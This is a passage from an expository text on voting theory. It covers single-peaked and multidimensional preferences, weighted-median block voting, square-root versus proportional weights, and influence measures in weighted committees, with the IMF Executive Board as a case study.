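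Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when the condition fails, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, even one far from everybody's ideal point. His result assumes that voters prefer whichever point is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance and that they vote sincerely in each pairwise contest. Under these conditions, whoever chooses the order of the votes may be able to choose the result.

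The result also depends on how people combine the issues. If the council members added up their differences on roads and schools instead of using the straight-line distance, (2, 0) would be the Condorcet winner. Osborne calls these city-block preferences, because people judge distances as if walking along a grid of streets. With two issues and an odd number of voters, the position that takes the median on each issue is always a Condorcet winner, but with three or more issues there may be none.

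#### Deciding each issue separately

A group can still get honest reports by taking the median on each issue separately. For the council, this gives 2 million for roads and nothing for schools. No member can get a result they like better by misreporting, but with straight-line distances, two of the three would prefer 1 million for each. The group therefore has to choose between honest reports and a result that no majority would want to replace, which may not exist.

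Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that, for a class of preferences that treat the issues separately, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity decides one issue at a time. In 1993, Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended the median approach to alternatives on a grid. According to *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (2013), their version of single-peakedness requires a voter to prefer *x* to *y* whenever *x* lies between the voter's ideal point and *y* on every issue.

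Someone who wants either a bridge or a ferry, but not both, violates this condition. If their first choice is the bridge alone, having neither lies between that choice and the ferry alone, yet they prefer the ferry alone to having neither. In separate votes, whether they should support the ferry would depend on whether the bridge is going to win. A group should therefore combine such closely connected questions into one decision.

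### Weaker structures that still help

Sometimes it is easier to order the voters than the alternatives. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other.

| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | *a* | *c* |
| Second | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| Last | *c* | *b* | *a* |

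No line fits these three rankings, because each alternative is some voter's last choice and only the two alternatives at the ends of a line can be ranked last. But the preferences are single-crossing, and the majority's ranking is the same as voter 2's. Osborne proves that when preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, the majority's ranking is always the same as the middle voter's. In his example, people with different incomes choose among simple tax-and-subsidy schemes. If the schemes do not change who earns more than whom, ordering voters by income makes their preferences single-crossing.

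The alternatives can also form a tree, a network of branches without loops. For example, one compromise might be connected to three rival proposals that have nothing else in common. Preferences are single-peaked on the tree if they fall along every path away from a voter's favourite. Osborne shows that an odd number of voters then always has a Condorcet winner. One can find it by starting with an alternative at the tip of a branch. If it is the favourite of most voters, it wins. Otherwise one removes it and repeats the test on the remaining tree.

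Lines, trees and grids are median spaces, in which any three points have exactly one point that lies between each pair of them. Rules based on medians can also be strategy-proof in these spaces, but a Condorcet winner may not exist, for example when voters have city-block preferences on three issues.

### Testing the assumption on data

A quick test is to count the different alternatives that voters rank last. If there are more than two, no line fits everyone. The earlier example with seven voters has a Condorcet winner, *c*, but fails this test because *a*, *c* and *d* are each somebody's last choice. Passing the test does not guarantee that a line exists, because the remaining alternatives must fit as well. *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, by Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, gives a fast algorithm that finds an order that fits everyone if there is one, using voters' last choices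 to build the line from the outside in.

A large group is unlikely to fit any order exactly, so a more useful measure, usually called *S*, is the largest share of voters who fit a single order. In the seven-voter example, the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* fits four voters and no order fits more, so *S* is 4/7, or 57 percent. With three alternatives, the best order has in the middle the alternative that the fewest voters rank last. With many alternatives, finding the best order can take a lot of computation.

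A high *S* is not always evidence that the alternatives lie on a line. Each ranking fits 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the *k*! possible orders, so an order chosen at random fits 2ᵏ⁻¹/*k*! of the voters on average, and the best order must do at least as well. *S* is therefore at least 67 percent with three alternatives, 33 percent with four and 13 percent with five. The three-voter majority cycle has an *S* of exactly two thirds, so a group learns very little from finding that 70 percent of its members fit a line of three alternatives.

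#### Deliberative polls

Discussion can bring preferences closer to a line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared *S* before and after deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend to discuss in small groups and question experts, and then interview them again.

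*S* increased after deliberation. It increased more for issues that had received less public attention, and for participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, judging by what they knew at the end. Participants did not generally come to agree on what to do, so greater agreement does not explain the increase.

List and colleagues suggest that participants may instead come to agree on what the choice is about. In a discussion of energy, for example, they may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas lies between them. They can then agree on this order and still disagree about which option is best. Or participants may simply copy the rankings of politicians they trust. The link with knowledge is some evidence for the first explanation, though people who learned more may have differed in other ways.

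A group that wants to use the median rule could therefore hold a discussion before it votes, especially on an unfamiliar issue. An ordinary meeting probably won't have the same effect as a weekend with balanced briefing materials and trained moderators.

#### Ranked ballots

Real elections with many candidates rarely come close to fitting one line. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* tested two sets of ranked election ballots. The best line fitted less than 2.9 percent of voters in one and less than 0.4 percent in the other. Even after aggressive adjustments, such as ignoring some candidates on each ballot, the figures rose only to about 50 and 25 percent.

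With two dimensions, the best arrangement fitted 65.7 and 47.3 percent of voters without any adjustments. The improvement is large partly because a two-dimensional arrangement can rule out very few rankings. In one of the paper's examples, placing five candidates on two axes yields only two restrictions. Voters who like the first candidate best must rank the second above the fifth, and voters who like the fifth best must rank the second above the first.

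Groups that use approval ballots can look for gaps in the ballots instead. If the candidates lie on a line, each voter should approve an unbroken stretch of it. The simplest method in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) chooses the order that leaves the fewest ballots with gaps. But it treats a voter who skips one candidate in the middle the same as one who approves only the two extremes, so a group that expects small departures from the line may prefer a method that accounts for how badly each ballot fits.

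Majority cycles can be rare even when preferences fit a line poorly. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, which had seven candidates on average. About 74 percent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service also had one. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found a Condorcet winner in most of the elections they built from sports results, music charts and similar rankings. So a group whose preferences do not fit a line can often still elect a Condorcet winner, but it cannot rely on its members to rank the alternatives honestly. A false ballot can create a cycle even when honest ballots would produce none.

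## Finding a group's best rule when the alternatives lie on a line

With three or more alternatives, a group may have no dominant way to cast its votes. It does have one if the alternatives lie on a line, the weighted median wins, and the group likes an outcome less the further it lies from the group's favourite point. The group should then put its whole weight on its favourite point. The argument builds on a model from Kurz, Maaser and Napel's *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), which addresses a separate question, how much weight groups of different sizes should have.

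### Representatives at the median

In the model, every group member has single-peaked preferences and an ideal point on a line, such as a preferred tax rate. Each group sends one representative, who shares the ideal point of the group's median member. This amounts to block voting because one delegate with a group's full weight is equivalent to several delegates who all vote the same way (Kurz, Maaser and Napel 2018, *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*).

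The outcome is the weighted median, the position at which the accumulated weight, counted from one end, first passes half the total. Suppose three groups have weights of 2, 3 and 4, and their representatives want tax rates of 20, 30 and 45 percent. Half the total weight is 4.5. The running total is 2 at 20 percent and 5 at 30 percent, so the outcome is 30 percent. This rate also beats any other in a weighted majority vote.

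No group's median member gains by sending a representative with different views. As with an ordinary median, a false position either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further from what that member wants. The group that wants 20 percent changes nothing by sending someone who wants 10. If it sends someone who wants 35, the running total at 30 percent is only 3, so the outcome rises to 35. The group that wants 45 changes nothing by sending someone who wants 60, and it lowers the rate to 25 by sending someone who wants 25.

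Individual members have no reason to misreport their preferences to their own group either. Also, no set of members can all gain by misreporting together, because every strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences prevents this, according to *Obvious group manipulations in voting*.

These results hold only when the weights are fixed. In *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023), voters delegate to proxies, and each proxy's weight depends on how many followers it attracts. The weighted median still gives followers no reason to misreport, but a proxy can gain by moving to a position that attracts the median voter.

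### How often a group is pivotal

A group is pivotal in this model when its representative is the weighted median. Kurz and colleagues prove that, as the number of groups grows, the chances Pᵢ and Pⱼ that groups *i* and *j* are pivotal approach the ratio

Pᵢ / Pⱼ = wᵢ fᵢ(M) / ( wⱼ fⱼ(M) )

Here *w* is a group's weight and *M* is the centre of opinion, meaning that every group's median is equally likely to fall to its left or right. The density fᵢ(M) measures how likely group *i*'s median is to fall very close to *M*.

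The proof has two main steps. First, with many independent groups, the weighted median almost certainly lies in a narrow interval around *M*, so a group has a real chance of being pivotal only if its own median falls in that interval. The probability that it does is proportional to fᵢ(M). Second, all left-to-right orders of the groups inside the interval are almost equally likely. The pivotal group is the one whose weight takes the running total past half, and in a random order a group's chance of being pivotal is roughly proportional to its weight.

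The theorem assumes a limited number of types of group, each making up a fixed share of the whole as more groups join. It also assumes that the groups' medians are independent and have smooth densities near *M*. Kurz and colleagues report that simulations with between 10 and 50 groups already come close to the predicted result.

### Two rules for choosing weights

Kurz and colleagues want every person to have the same influence, judged before anyone knows what the issues will be. In a group of nᵢ people, each has a 1/nᵢ chance of being the median member. For influence to be equal, a group's chance of being pivotal must therefore be proportional to its size.

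Measuring a person's influence by how much their taking part changes the outcome leads to the same requirement. If 100 people have ideal points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and one stays home, the group's median moves by about 0.005 on average. In a group of 200, it moves by half as much.

According to the theorem, a group's chance of being pivotal is proportional to nᵢ if the weights are proportional to nᵢ/fᵢ(M). The right weights therefore depend on how a group's size affects the density of its median.

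#### Independent opinions

If everyone's ideal point is independent and comes from the same distribution, with density g(M) at the centre, the median of a large group is approximately normal with standard deviation

1 / ( 2 g(M) √nᵢ )

The density of a normal distribution at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so fᵢ(M) is proportional to √nᵢ. Dividing nᵢ by √nᵢ gives weights proportional to the square root of population.

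A group four times as large as another therefore has a median that varies half as much. Its representative is twice as likely to be in the middle of the assembly and, with equal weights, would be pivotal twice as often. The larger group needs to be pivotal four times as often, and giving it twice the smaller group's weight makes up the difference.

#### Opinions that differ between groups

People in the same country or party often share experiences that move their opinions in the same direction. Kurz and colleagues represent this by adding a random shift to each group, the same for all its members. If both the shifts and the personal differences are normal, the variance of a group's median is

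πσ²/(2nᵢ) + τ²

where σ² is the variance of personal opinions within a group and τ² is the variance of the shifts. Only the first part shrinks as the group grows. In a group of millions it is tiny, so the shift accounts for nearly all the variation, and large and small groups have medians with almost the same density at the centre. The fair weights are then proportional to population.

The table compares a group with one a quarter of its size. A value of 2 means that the larger group's figure is twice the smaller group's.

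| Weight of the larger group | Chance of being pivotal, independent opinions | Influence per member, independent opinions | Chance of being pivotal, large shifts | Influence per member, large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Very small differences between groups are enough to move the fair weights from the square-root rule to nearly proportional weights. Suppose the groups have one million and four million members, and personal opinions on a tax rate have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The square-root rule gives a weight ratio of 2, and proportional weights give 4. If the shifts have a standard deviation of a hundredth of a point, the formula gives a fair ratio of 2.9. With a tenth of a point, it gives 3.98.

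Kurz and colleagues therefore think that anyone who assumes independent opinions needs a special reason. One possible reason is that a constitution should ignore the differences that happen to exist when it is written. Kurz and colleagues make no recommendation for the Council of the European Union.

With few groups, weights proportional to population may still not give each group power proportional to its population. Three groups with 49, 46 and 5 percent of the weight all have the same power, because any two of them form a majority. In their 2018 paper, Kurz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing weights so that each group's Shapley value is proportional to its population. If the groups' weights are added one at a time, a group's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which its weight takes the total past the threshold. In this example, it is one third for each group.

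### Penrose's square-root rule

The statistician Lionel Penrose had reached the square-root rule for two alternatives in 1946, when people were discussing the design of the United Nations. He assumed that everyone votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. A member of a group is then pivotal within it if the other members are evenly split, which has a probability of about

√( 2 / (πnᵢ) )

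A member's chance of deciding how the group votes is about 8 percent in a group of 101 and 4 percent in a group of 401. Making the group four times as large therefore halves this chance rather than cutting it to a quarter. To compensate, the larger group must be pivotal twice as often.

The two models produce the same rule for different reasons, as this comparison of the larger group with the smaller one makes clear.

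| | Two alternatives | A line |
|---|---|---|
| A member's chance of deciding the group's position | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The group's chance of being pivotal with equal weights | 1 | 2 |
| A member's influence with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the alternatives lie on a line, a large group's representative is near the centre more often than a small group's, which gives the large group an advantage in the assembly. This advantage offsets half of the greater disadvantage that its members have within the group. With two alternatives, a large group has no advantage in the assembly, because every group is equally likely to vote yes or no.

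Kurz and colleagues warn that the match need not hold when there are more than two alternatives but still finitely many. As alternatives are added, the disadvantage within the group and the advantage in the assembly both grow, but at different speeds. Together they give a square root with two alternatives and with a continuous line, but not in general for numbers in between. A committee choosing among five tax rates therefore cannot rely on the square-root rule, even if its members' opinions are independent.

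Penrose's assumption that people vote independently also fits real elections poorly. It implies that the typical margin, as a share of the votes, is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (2022) reports evidence, including from European elections, that margins shrink much more slowly than this as groups grow.

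### From weights to internal rules

In the 2017 model, a designer chooses the weights and every group uses the same internal rule, so the model does not determine which rule a group would choose for itself. The best weights can depend on the internal rule, so a designer who assumes the wrong rule can choose the wrong weights. With two alternatives and independent opinions, *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (2022) finds that the best weights for welfare are proportional to the square root of population if groups use winner-take-all. Its measure for the proportional rule is highest when weights are proportional to population.

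If we take the weights as given, where a group should place its own weight follows from how a weighted median works. This argument is not in Kurz and colleagues' paper.

#### The outcomes a group can reach

Let *w* be the group's weight and *W* the total weight of all groups. Let F(x) be the weight that the other groups have placed at *x* or to its left. Wherever the group places its own weight, the running total at *x* is at least F(x) and at most F(x) + w. This limits the outcome in both directions:

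- The lowest outcome the group can reach, *L*, is the first point at which F(x) + w is more than W/2.
- The highest, *H*, is the first point at which F(x) is more than W/2, or the right end of the line if there is no such point.

Suppose the group places its whole weight at a point *p*. If *p* lies between *L* and *H*, the running total is no more than half before *p* and more than half at *p*, so *p* wins. If *p* is left of *L*, *L* wins, and if *p* is right of *H*, *H* wins. So the group can reach every point from *L* to *H* and no others, and a block vote at *p* produces the reachable outcome nearest to *p*.

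If the group's payoff falls as the outcome moves away from its favourite point *p* in either direction, casting all its weight for *p* does at least as well as any other allocation, whatever the other groups do. If the other groups may also divide their weight freely and this group has no more than half the total, every other allocation does worse in some situation, so block voting for *p* is a dominant strategy.

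For example, suppose a group's five members have one vote each and want to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 million on a project. The other groups cast four votes for spending nothing and six for 50 million. The group can make any budget from 0 to 50 million win, such as 30 million, by placing all five votes on it. Under the proportional rule, each member's vote goes to that member's ideal point, and the winner is the eighth-lowest of the 15 votes, which is 40 million.

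#### The median or the mean

Which of these outcomes is better for the group depends on how much members lose as the budget moves away from their ideal points.

| Budget | Members' total distance from it | Total of their squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million, the median | 110 | 5,500 |
| 40 million, the mean | 120 | 5,000 |

If each member's loss grows linearly with distance from their ideal point, the group's favourite point is the median ideal point, and a block vote for 30 million is best. If losses grow with the square of distance, the favourite point is the mean, and a block vote for 40 million is best. The proportional rule also elects 40 million here, but only because of how the other groups happen to vote. If their ten votes were split five and five, the proportional rule would elect 30 million, while a block vote for 40 million would still win.

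The median is easier to use because, unlike the mean, it gives members no reason to misreport their ideal points. A group with squared losses, for which the mean is best, must therefore find a way to learn its members' ideal points other than asking them, or accept the median as an approximation.

The case of losses proportional to distance has some precedent. In *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2020) describe a result by Procaccia and Tennenholtz. Each agent controls several locations and wants to minimise their total distance to a facility. If the facility goes to the median of the agents' medians, no agent can gain by misreporting its locations.

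#### Groups with more than one peak

A group's average payoff can have two peaks even if every member's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose 60 percent of a group want a tax rate of 20 percent and the rest want 40 percent. Each member gets a payoff of 1 from their favourite rate, 0.1 from a rate of 30 percent and 0 from the rate the others want. The group's average payoff is then 0.6 at 20 percent, 0.1 at 30 percent and 0.4 at 40 percent.

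If two other groups of equal weight vote for 30 and 40, a block vote for 20 leads to a rate of 30 and gives the group a payoff of 0.1, while a block vote for 40 would give it 0.4. But if the others vote for 20 and 30, a block vote for 20 gives the group 0.6 and one for 40 gives it only 0.1. The group has no dominant strategy because its members value the compromise of 30 so little. This problem cannot arise if every member's losses grow at a constant or increasing rate with distance, because the group's total payoff then has no second peak.

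### The three-group example under the weighted median

The alternatives in the earlier example fit on a line in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Group 1's best allocation of its six votes still depended on what group 2 did, because the top-level rule was plurality. The table shows what happens if the weighted median wins instead. The total weight is 24, so the winner is the alternative at which the running total passes 12.

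| Group 1's rule | Case 1: running total at *a*, then *b* | Winner in case 1 | Case 2: running total at *a*, then *b* | Winner in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 6, 14 | *b* | 11, 14 | *b* |
| Proportional | 3.6, 14 | *b* | 8.6, 14 | *b* |

Both rules elect *b* in both cases, so group 1 always gets an average payoff of 0.76 and no longer needs to know the probability *p* of case 1. At *p* = 0.5, this payoff is nearly twice what the better of the two rules gave it under plurality. Group 1 does better under plurality only if *p* is below about 0.095, when it can be nearly certain of electing *a*.

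The two internal rules are equally good here because group 1 cannot elect *a* under either. If group 2 gave seven votes to *a* and one to *b*, the running total at *a* would be 13 under winner-take-all, enough to elect *a*, but only 10.6 under the proportional rule, so *b* would still win. Group 1 would then get 0.84 from winner-take-all and 0.76 from the proportional rule.

A group therefore needs to check both that the alternatives lie on a line and that the decision selects the weighted median. An assembly that compares proposals in pairs by weighted majority may select the weighted median, but an American presidential election with three candidates does not, even if everyone agrees on the candidates' order from left to right.

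### Whether every group could do better

Like winner-take-all with two alternatives, block voting on a line can leave every group worse off than some other set of rules would.

The two-alternative case is a special case of the line. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, points out that the model reduces to Penrose's if ideal points can take only two values. Kikuchi and Koriyama's dilemma therefore also arises on the line when all members want one of two positions. Every group gains strictly from the better set of rules, so each would still gain if opinions were spread slightly around the two positions.

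A short argument extends the result to ideal points spread along the whole line, if losses are proportional to distance. Under the proportional rule, each group divides its weight equally among its members' ideal points. The weighted median of all these points minimises

w₁ × (average distance in group 1) + … + wₙ × (average distance in group *n*)

No other method can then make one group better off on average without hurting another, because doing so would require a smaller total. When every group votes as a block, the total is larger whenever the outcome is worse by this measure. If the groups are independent and have the same size, weight and distribution of opinions, they share the loss equally, so every group is worse off under block voting even though it is each group's dominant strategy.

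The loss from block voting can be small. In an example with three groups of three members, ideal points are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The median of the group medians differs from the median of all nine members three sevenths of the time, and when they differ, the two are adjacent members' ideal points. The average distance between members and the outcome is 0.227 under block voting and 0.222 under the proportional rule, a difference of about 2 percent.

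Clustered opinions can make the loss much larger. Suppose there are three groups of ten people. In two of them, six members want 0 and four want 10, and everyone in the third wants 10. Block voting elects 0, although 18 of the 30 people want 10, while the proportional rule elects 10. The total distance between the outcome and what people want is 180 under block voting, 50% more than the 120 under the proportional rule.

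Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove that, when groups are of equal size and any point on the line can be chosen, the total distance from members to the median of the group medians is at most three times the smallest possible total. The total comes close to this limit when slightly more than half the members of slightly more than half the groups want 0 and everyone else wants 1. The outcome is then 0, although only about a quarter of all members want it. No strategy-proof method that works through group representatives has a better guarantee. If only certain points on the line are available, the best guarantee for such methods rises to seven times the minimum. Filos-Ratsikas, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Distortion of Distributed Facility Location*, give exact limits for other aims, such as minimizing the greatest distance between any member and the outcome.

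These limits apply to the worst-case total across all members, so they do not show that every group loses. When weights and sizes differ, a change that lowers the total distance may hurt a small group, as the switch to the proportional rule hurt Wyoming in the three-state example. No published proof seems to settle whether some other set of rules is always better for every group when weights are unequal and ideal points are spread along the line.

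The loss from block voting depends on how opinions vary. If every group were unanimous, block voting and the proportional rule would place all weight at the same points and produce the same outcome, so block voting would be efficient. Block voting loses efficiency when members of a group disagree, because the assembly cannot see that disagreement. A union where opinions differ mainly between countries therefore loses less from block voting than one with the same disagreements inside every country.

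## Measuring a group's influence when there is no line

Candidates for a job often have no left-to-right order that everyone accepts, so a group choosing among them cannot rely on the weighted median. It can still measure its influence by checking who wins under every combination of rankings that the groups might submit. *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) provides a model for this.

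In a weighted committee game, each group submits one ranking of all the alternatives, and the top-level rule counts it once for each of the group's votes. A fixed order of the alternatives settles ties.

### Three winners from the same rankings

Mayer and Napel (2021), in *Weighted Scoring Committees*, give an example with three groups and three alternatives.

| Rank | Group 1 (6 votes) | Group 2 (4 votes) | Group 3 (3 votes) |
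|---|---|---|---|
| First | *b* | *a* | *a* |
| Second | *c* | *c* | *b* |
| Last | *a* | *b* | *c* |

The next table applies four top-level rules to these rankings. Copeland's rule elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise majority votes, and antiplurality elects the one ranked last in the fewest votes.

| Top-level rule | What it counts | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
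| Plurality | Votes ranking it first | 7 | 6 | 0 | *a* |
| Copeland | Pairwise wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | *a* |
| Borda | Points by rank | 14 | 15 | 10 | *b* |
| Antiplurality | Votes ranking it last | 6 | 4 | 3 | *c* |

Plurality, Borda and antiplurality differ only in how many points a second place earns. If a first place earns one point per vote, a second place *s* and a last place nothing, then *a* has 7 points, *b* has 6 + 3*s* and *c* has 10*s*. So *a* wins if *s* is below 1/3, *b* wins if *s* is between 1/3 and 6/7, and *c* wins if *s* is above 6/7, although no group ranks *c* first.

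### When different weights produce the same game

Two sets of weights are equivalent under a given rule if they produce the same winner for every combination of rankings. Kurz and colleagues also treat 3, 1 and 1 as the same game as 1, 3 and 1, since only the names of the groups differ.

With two alternatives and majority rule, weights of 6, 5 and 2 are equivalent to 1, 1 and 1, because any two groups outvote the third. With three alternatives and plurality, these weights are not equivalent. If all three groups have different favourites, the group with six votes wins, whereas equal weights produce a tie. Large differences in weight may also not matter. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, point out that under plurality a group with five votes facing three groups with one vote each is a dictator.

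A reform that replaces one set of weights with an equivalent one changes neither the decisions nor the groups' opportunities for strategic voting. The number of non-equivalent games therefore indicates how much a rule responds to weights. Kurz and colleagues counted these games by computer, and some calculations ran for more than six months.

| Groups | Alternatives | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Antiplurality |
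|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 51 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 505 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 34 | 5,255 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | Over 635,000 | 9 | 7 |

Under Copeland's rule, weights matter only through which sets of groups form a majority, so adding alternatives creates no new games. Adding alternatives can create new games under Black's rule, which is also based on pairwise votes. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda points. Weights of 6, 4 and 3 are therefore not equivalent to 4, 4 and 2, because the two sets of weights can give the most points to different alternatives when majority preferences form a cycle.

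Under plurality, the number of games stops growing once there are as many alternatives as groups, since three groups can have at most three favourites. Under antiplurality, the number falls, because when there are more alternatives than groups, at least one alternative is nobody's last choice, and it wins however large the groups are.

#### Why Borda is so sensitive

Under plurality, each group gives its whole weight to one of the two alternatives being compared, or to neither. Under Borda with three alternatives, a group can separate those two by either one or two points per vote. Small changes in weight can then matter, because the winner may depend on whether one group's weight exceeds, say, twice another's plus a third's.

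Kurz and colleagues work this out for weights of 5, 2 and 1, with ties going to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet.

- If the groups submit the rankings *c*, *a*, *b*; *a*, *b*, *c*; and *b*, *a*, *c*, then *a* and *c* tie with 10 points each, so *a* wins. For *a* to win under other weights too, w₁ must be at most 2w₂ + w₃.
- If they submit *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *b*, *a*, *c*, then *a* and *b* tie with 11 points each, and *a* wins again. This requires w₁ to be at least 2w₂ + w₃.

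Equivalent weights must therefore satisfy w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃. Weights of 7, 3 and 1 satisfy this and give the same game, but 6, 2 and 1 do not. Giving the largest group one extra vote elects *c* instead of *a* in the first case.

More alternatives make Borda even more sensitive, because a group can put more points between the top and bottom of its ranking. Suppose one group has nine votes, another has one, and there are 11 alternatives. If the large group ranks *x* first and *y* second, *x* leads by nine points. The small group can overturn this lead by ranking *y* first and *x* last, because its one vote then gives *y* ten more points than *x*.

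Scoring rules that give a second place a different value can be more sensitive than Borda. Mayer and Napel found up to 163 different games for rules between plurality and Borda and up to 229 for rules between Borda and antiplurality, again for three groups and three alternatives. Whether such sensitivity is desirable depends on the institution. It gives a party more reason to campaign for an extra seat, but it also lets a few members who switch parties change more decisions.

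### Measuring influence

Counting games shows whether a change in weights can matter, but not which groups gain influence or how much. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, measure a group's influence by how often a change in its ranking changes the winner. In the main version, each group is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the other groups.

The calculation takes a combination of rankings, replaces one group's ranking with a different one chosen at random, and checks whether the winner changes. It then averages over all combinations and divides by the corresponding figure for a dictator:

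influence = probability that the group's change alters the winner / probability that a dictator's change would

With three alternatives the denominator is 4/5, because one of the five ways a dictator can change its ranking keeps the same first choice. A group whose ranking never matters has an influence of 0, and a dictator has an influence of 1. With two alternatives, the measure is the group's chance of being pivotal under Penrose's assumptions.

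Suppose three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes use the Borda rule and rank the alternatives *b*, *c*, *a*; *a*, *b*, *c*; and *c*, *b*, *a*, respectively. Then *b* wins with 20 points, against 12 for *c* and 10 for *a*. Group 1 could change its ranking in five ways, four of which would make another alternative win. For group 2, three of the five possible changes would do so. Group 3 cannot change the result. Kurz and colleagues repeat this for all 216 combinations of rankings and for other rules.

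| Top-level rule | 6 votes, 3 alternatives | 5 votes, 3 alternatives | 3 votes, 3 alternatives | 6 votes, 5 alternatives | 5 votes, 5 alternatives | 3 votes, 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Two-round runoff | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Borda | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.361 | 0.763 | 0.646 | 0.384 |
| Copeland | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

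With two alternatives, all three groups have an influence of 0.5 under every rule. With three alternatives, the group with five votes has no more influence than the group with three votes under plurality, but much more under Borda.

Under plurality, the largest group's favourite wins unless the other two groups agree on a different one. With *m* alternatives, the other two have the same favourite with probability 1/m, so the largest group's influence is 1 − 1/m. Each of the others has an influence of (2/m)(1 − 1/m), because a change in its vote changes the result only when it joins or leaves an agreement with the other smaller group against the largest. With ten alternatives, the largest group's influence is 0.9 and each smaller group's is 0.18. So if groups vote sincerely and independently, adding candidates brings the largest group closer to dictatorship, even if it has less than half the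 votes.

An earlier version of *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) compared voting rules for every possible distribution of voting weight among three groups choosing from three alternatives. Plurality gives the group with the most weight at least as much influence as Copeland's rule or a runoff does, and gives each of the other two groups no more than they do.

The choice between plurality and Borda depends more on the exact weights. A group with 60 of 100 votes is a dictator under plurality but not under Borda. It can put its favourite only 60 points ahead of its second choice, while the other groups can put the second choice 80 points ahead of the favourite. To be a dictator under Borda with three alternatives, a group needs more than two thirds of the votes.

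More influence does not necessarily mean better results for the group, because the measure counts every change of winner, whether or not the group would prefer the new one.

### Choosing the head of the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund chooses its managing director through a weighted vote of its Executive Board. When Kurz and colleagues studied the Board, it had 24 directors. Seven represented a single country each, and the other 17 represented constituencies, which together contained 182 countries. A constituency's director casts all of its votes, and the number of votes depends mainly on its members' financial contributions.

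Under a procedure adopted in 2016, the Board can choose from a shortlist of three candidates "by a majority of the votes cast". It aims for consensus, but that consensus may depend on who would win a vote. The Fund did not specify what happens if no candidate gets more than half the votes, even when Kurz and colleagues asked. Kurz and colleagues therefore compared plurality, a runoff and Copeland's rule, using the voting weights from before and after a reform that took effect in 2016. They estimated influence by simulation because there are more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations of rankings.

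| Director's country or constituency | Vote share before reform | Vote share after reform | Plurality, before | Plurality, after | Runoff, after | Copeland, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72% | 16.47% | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| China | 3.80% | 6.07% | 0.122 | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Germany | 5.80% | 5.31% | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| India's constituency | 2.80% | 3.04% | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.109 |
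| Saudi Arabia | 2.80% | 2.01% | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.072 |

Influence is not proportional to votes. After the reform, the United States had 2.7 times as many votes as China but 3.6 times as much influence under plurality. A random change in the United States' ranking of the alternatives would have changed the winner about 56 percent of the time.

The reform raised China's influence by more than half under all three rules and hardly changed that of the United States. But for 20 of the 24 directors, the choice of rule affected their influence more than the reform did. The exceptions were China, Saudi Arabia and the constituencies led by Brazil and the Netherlands. The United States had the most influence under plurality and the least under a runoff, while the reverse was true for every other director. This is probably because a runoff lets directors whose candidate has been eliminated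 unite behind one of the remaining two.

Changing the voting rule also changes the winner more often than changing the weights does. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz and colleagues report that the old and new weights elect different candidates for about 5 percent of all combinations of rankings, while Copeland's rule and plurality elect different candidates for almost 15 percent. Countries that negotiated for years over fractions of a percentage point may therefore have had more to gain from settling the Board's voting rule.

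These figures describe the effect of the weights and rules without any information about the directors' opinions. They do not predict who would decide the next election, because real directors have allies and their rankings are not independent.

### How many alternatives a rule can handle

Copeland's rule needs a tie-break when three alternatives form a cycle, each winning one pairwise vote. A committee can avoid such cycles by requiring more than a simple majority for one alternative to beat another. It can use the Nakamura number to work out how large that majority must be.

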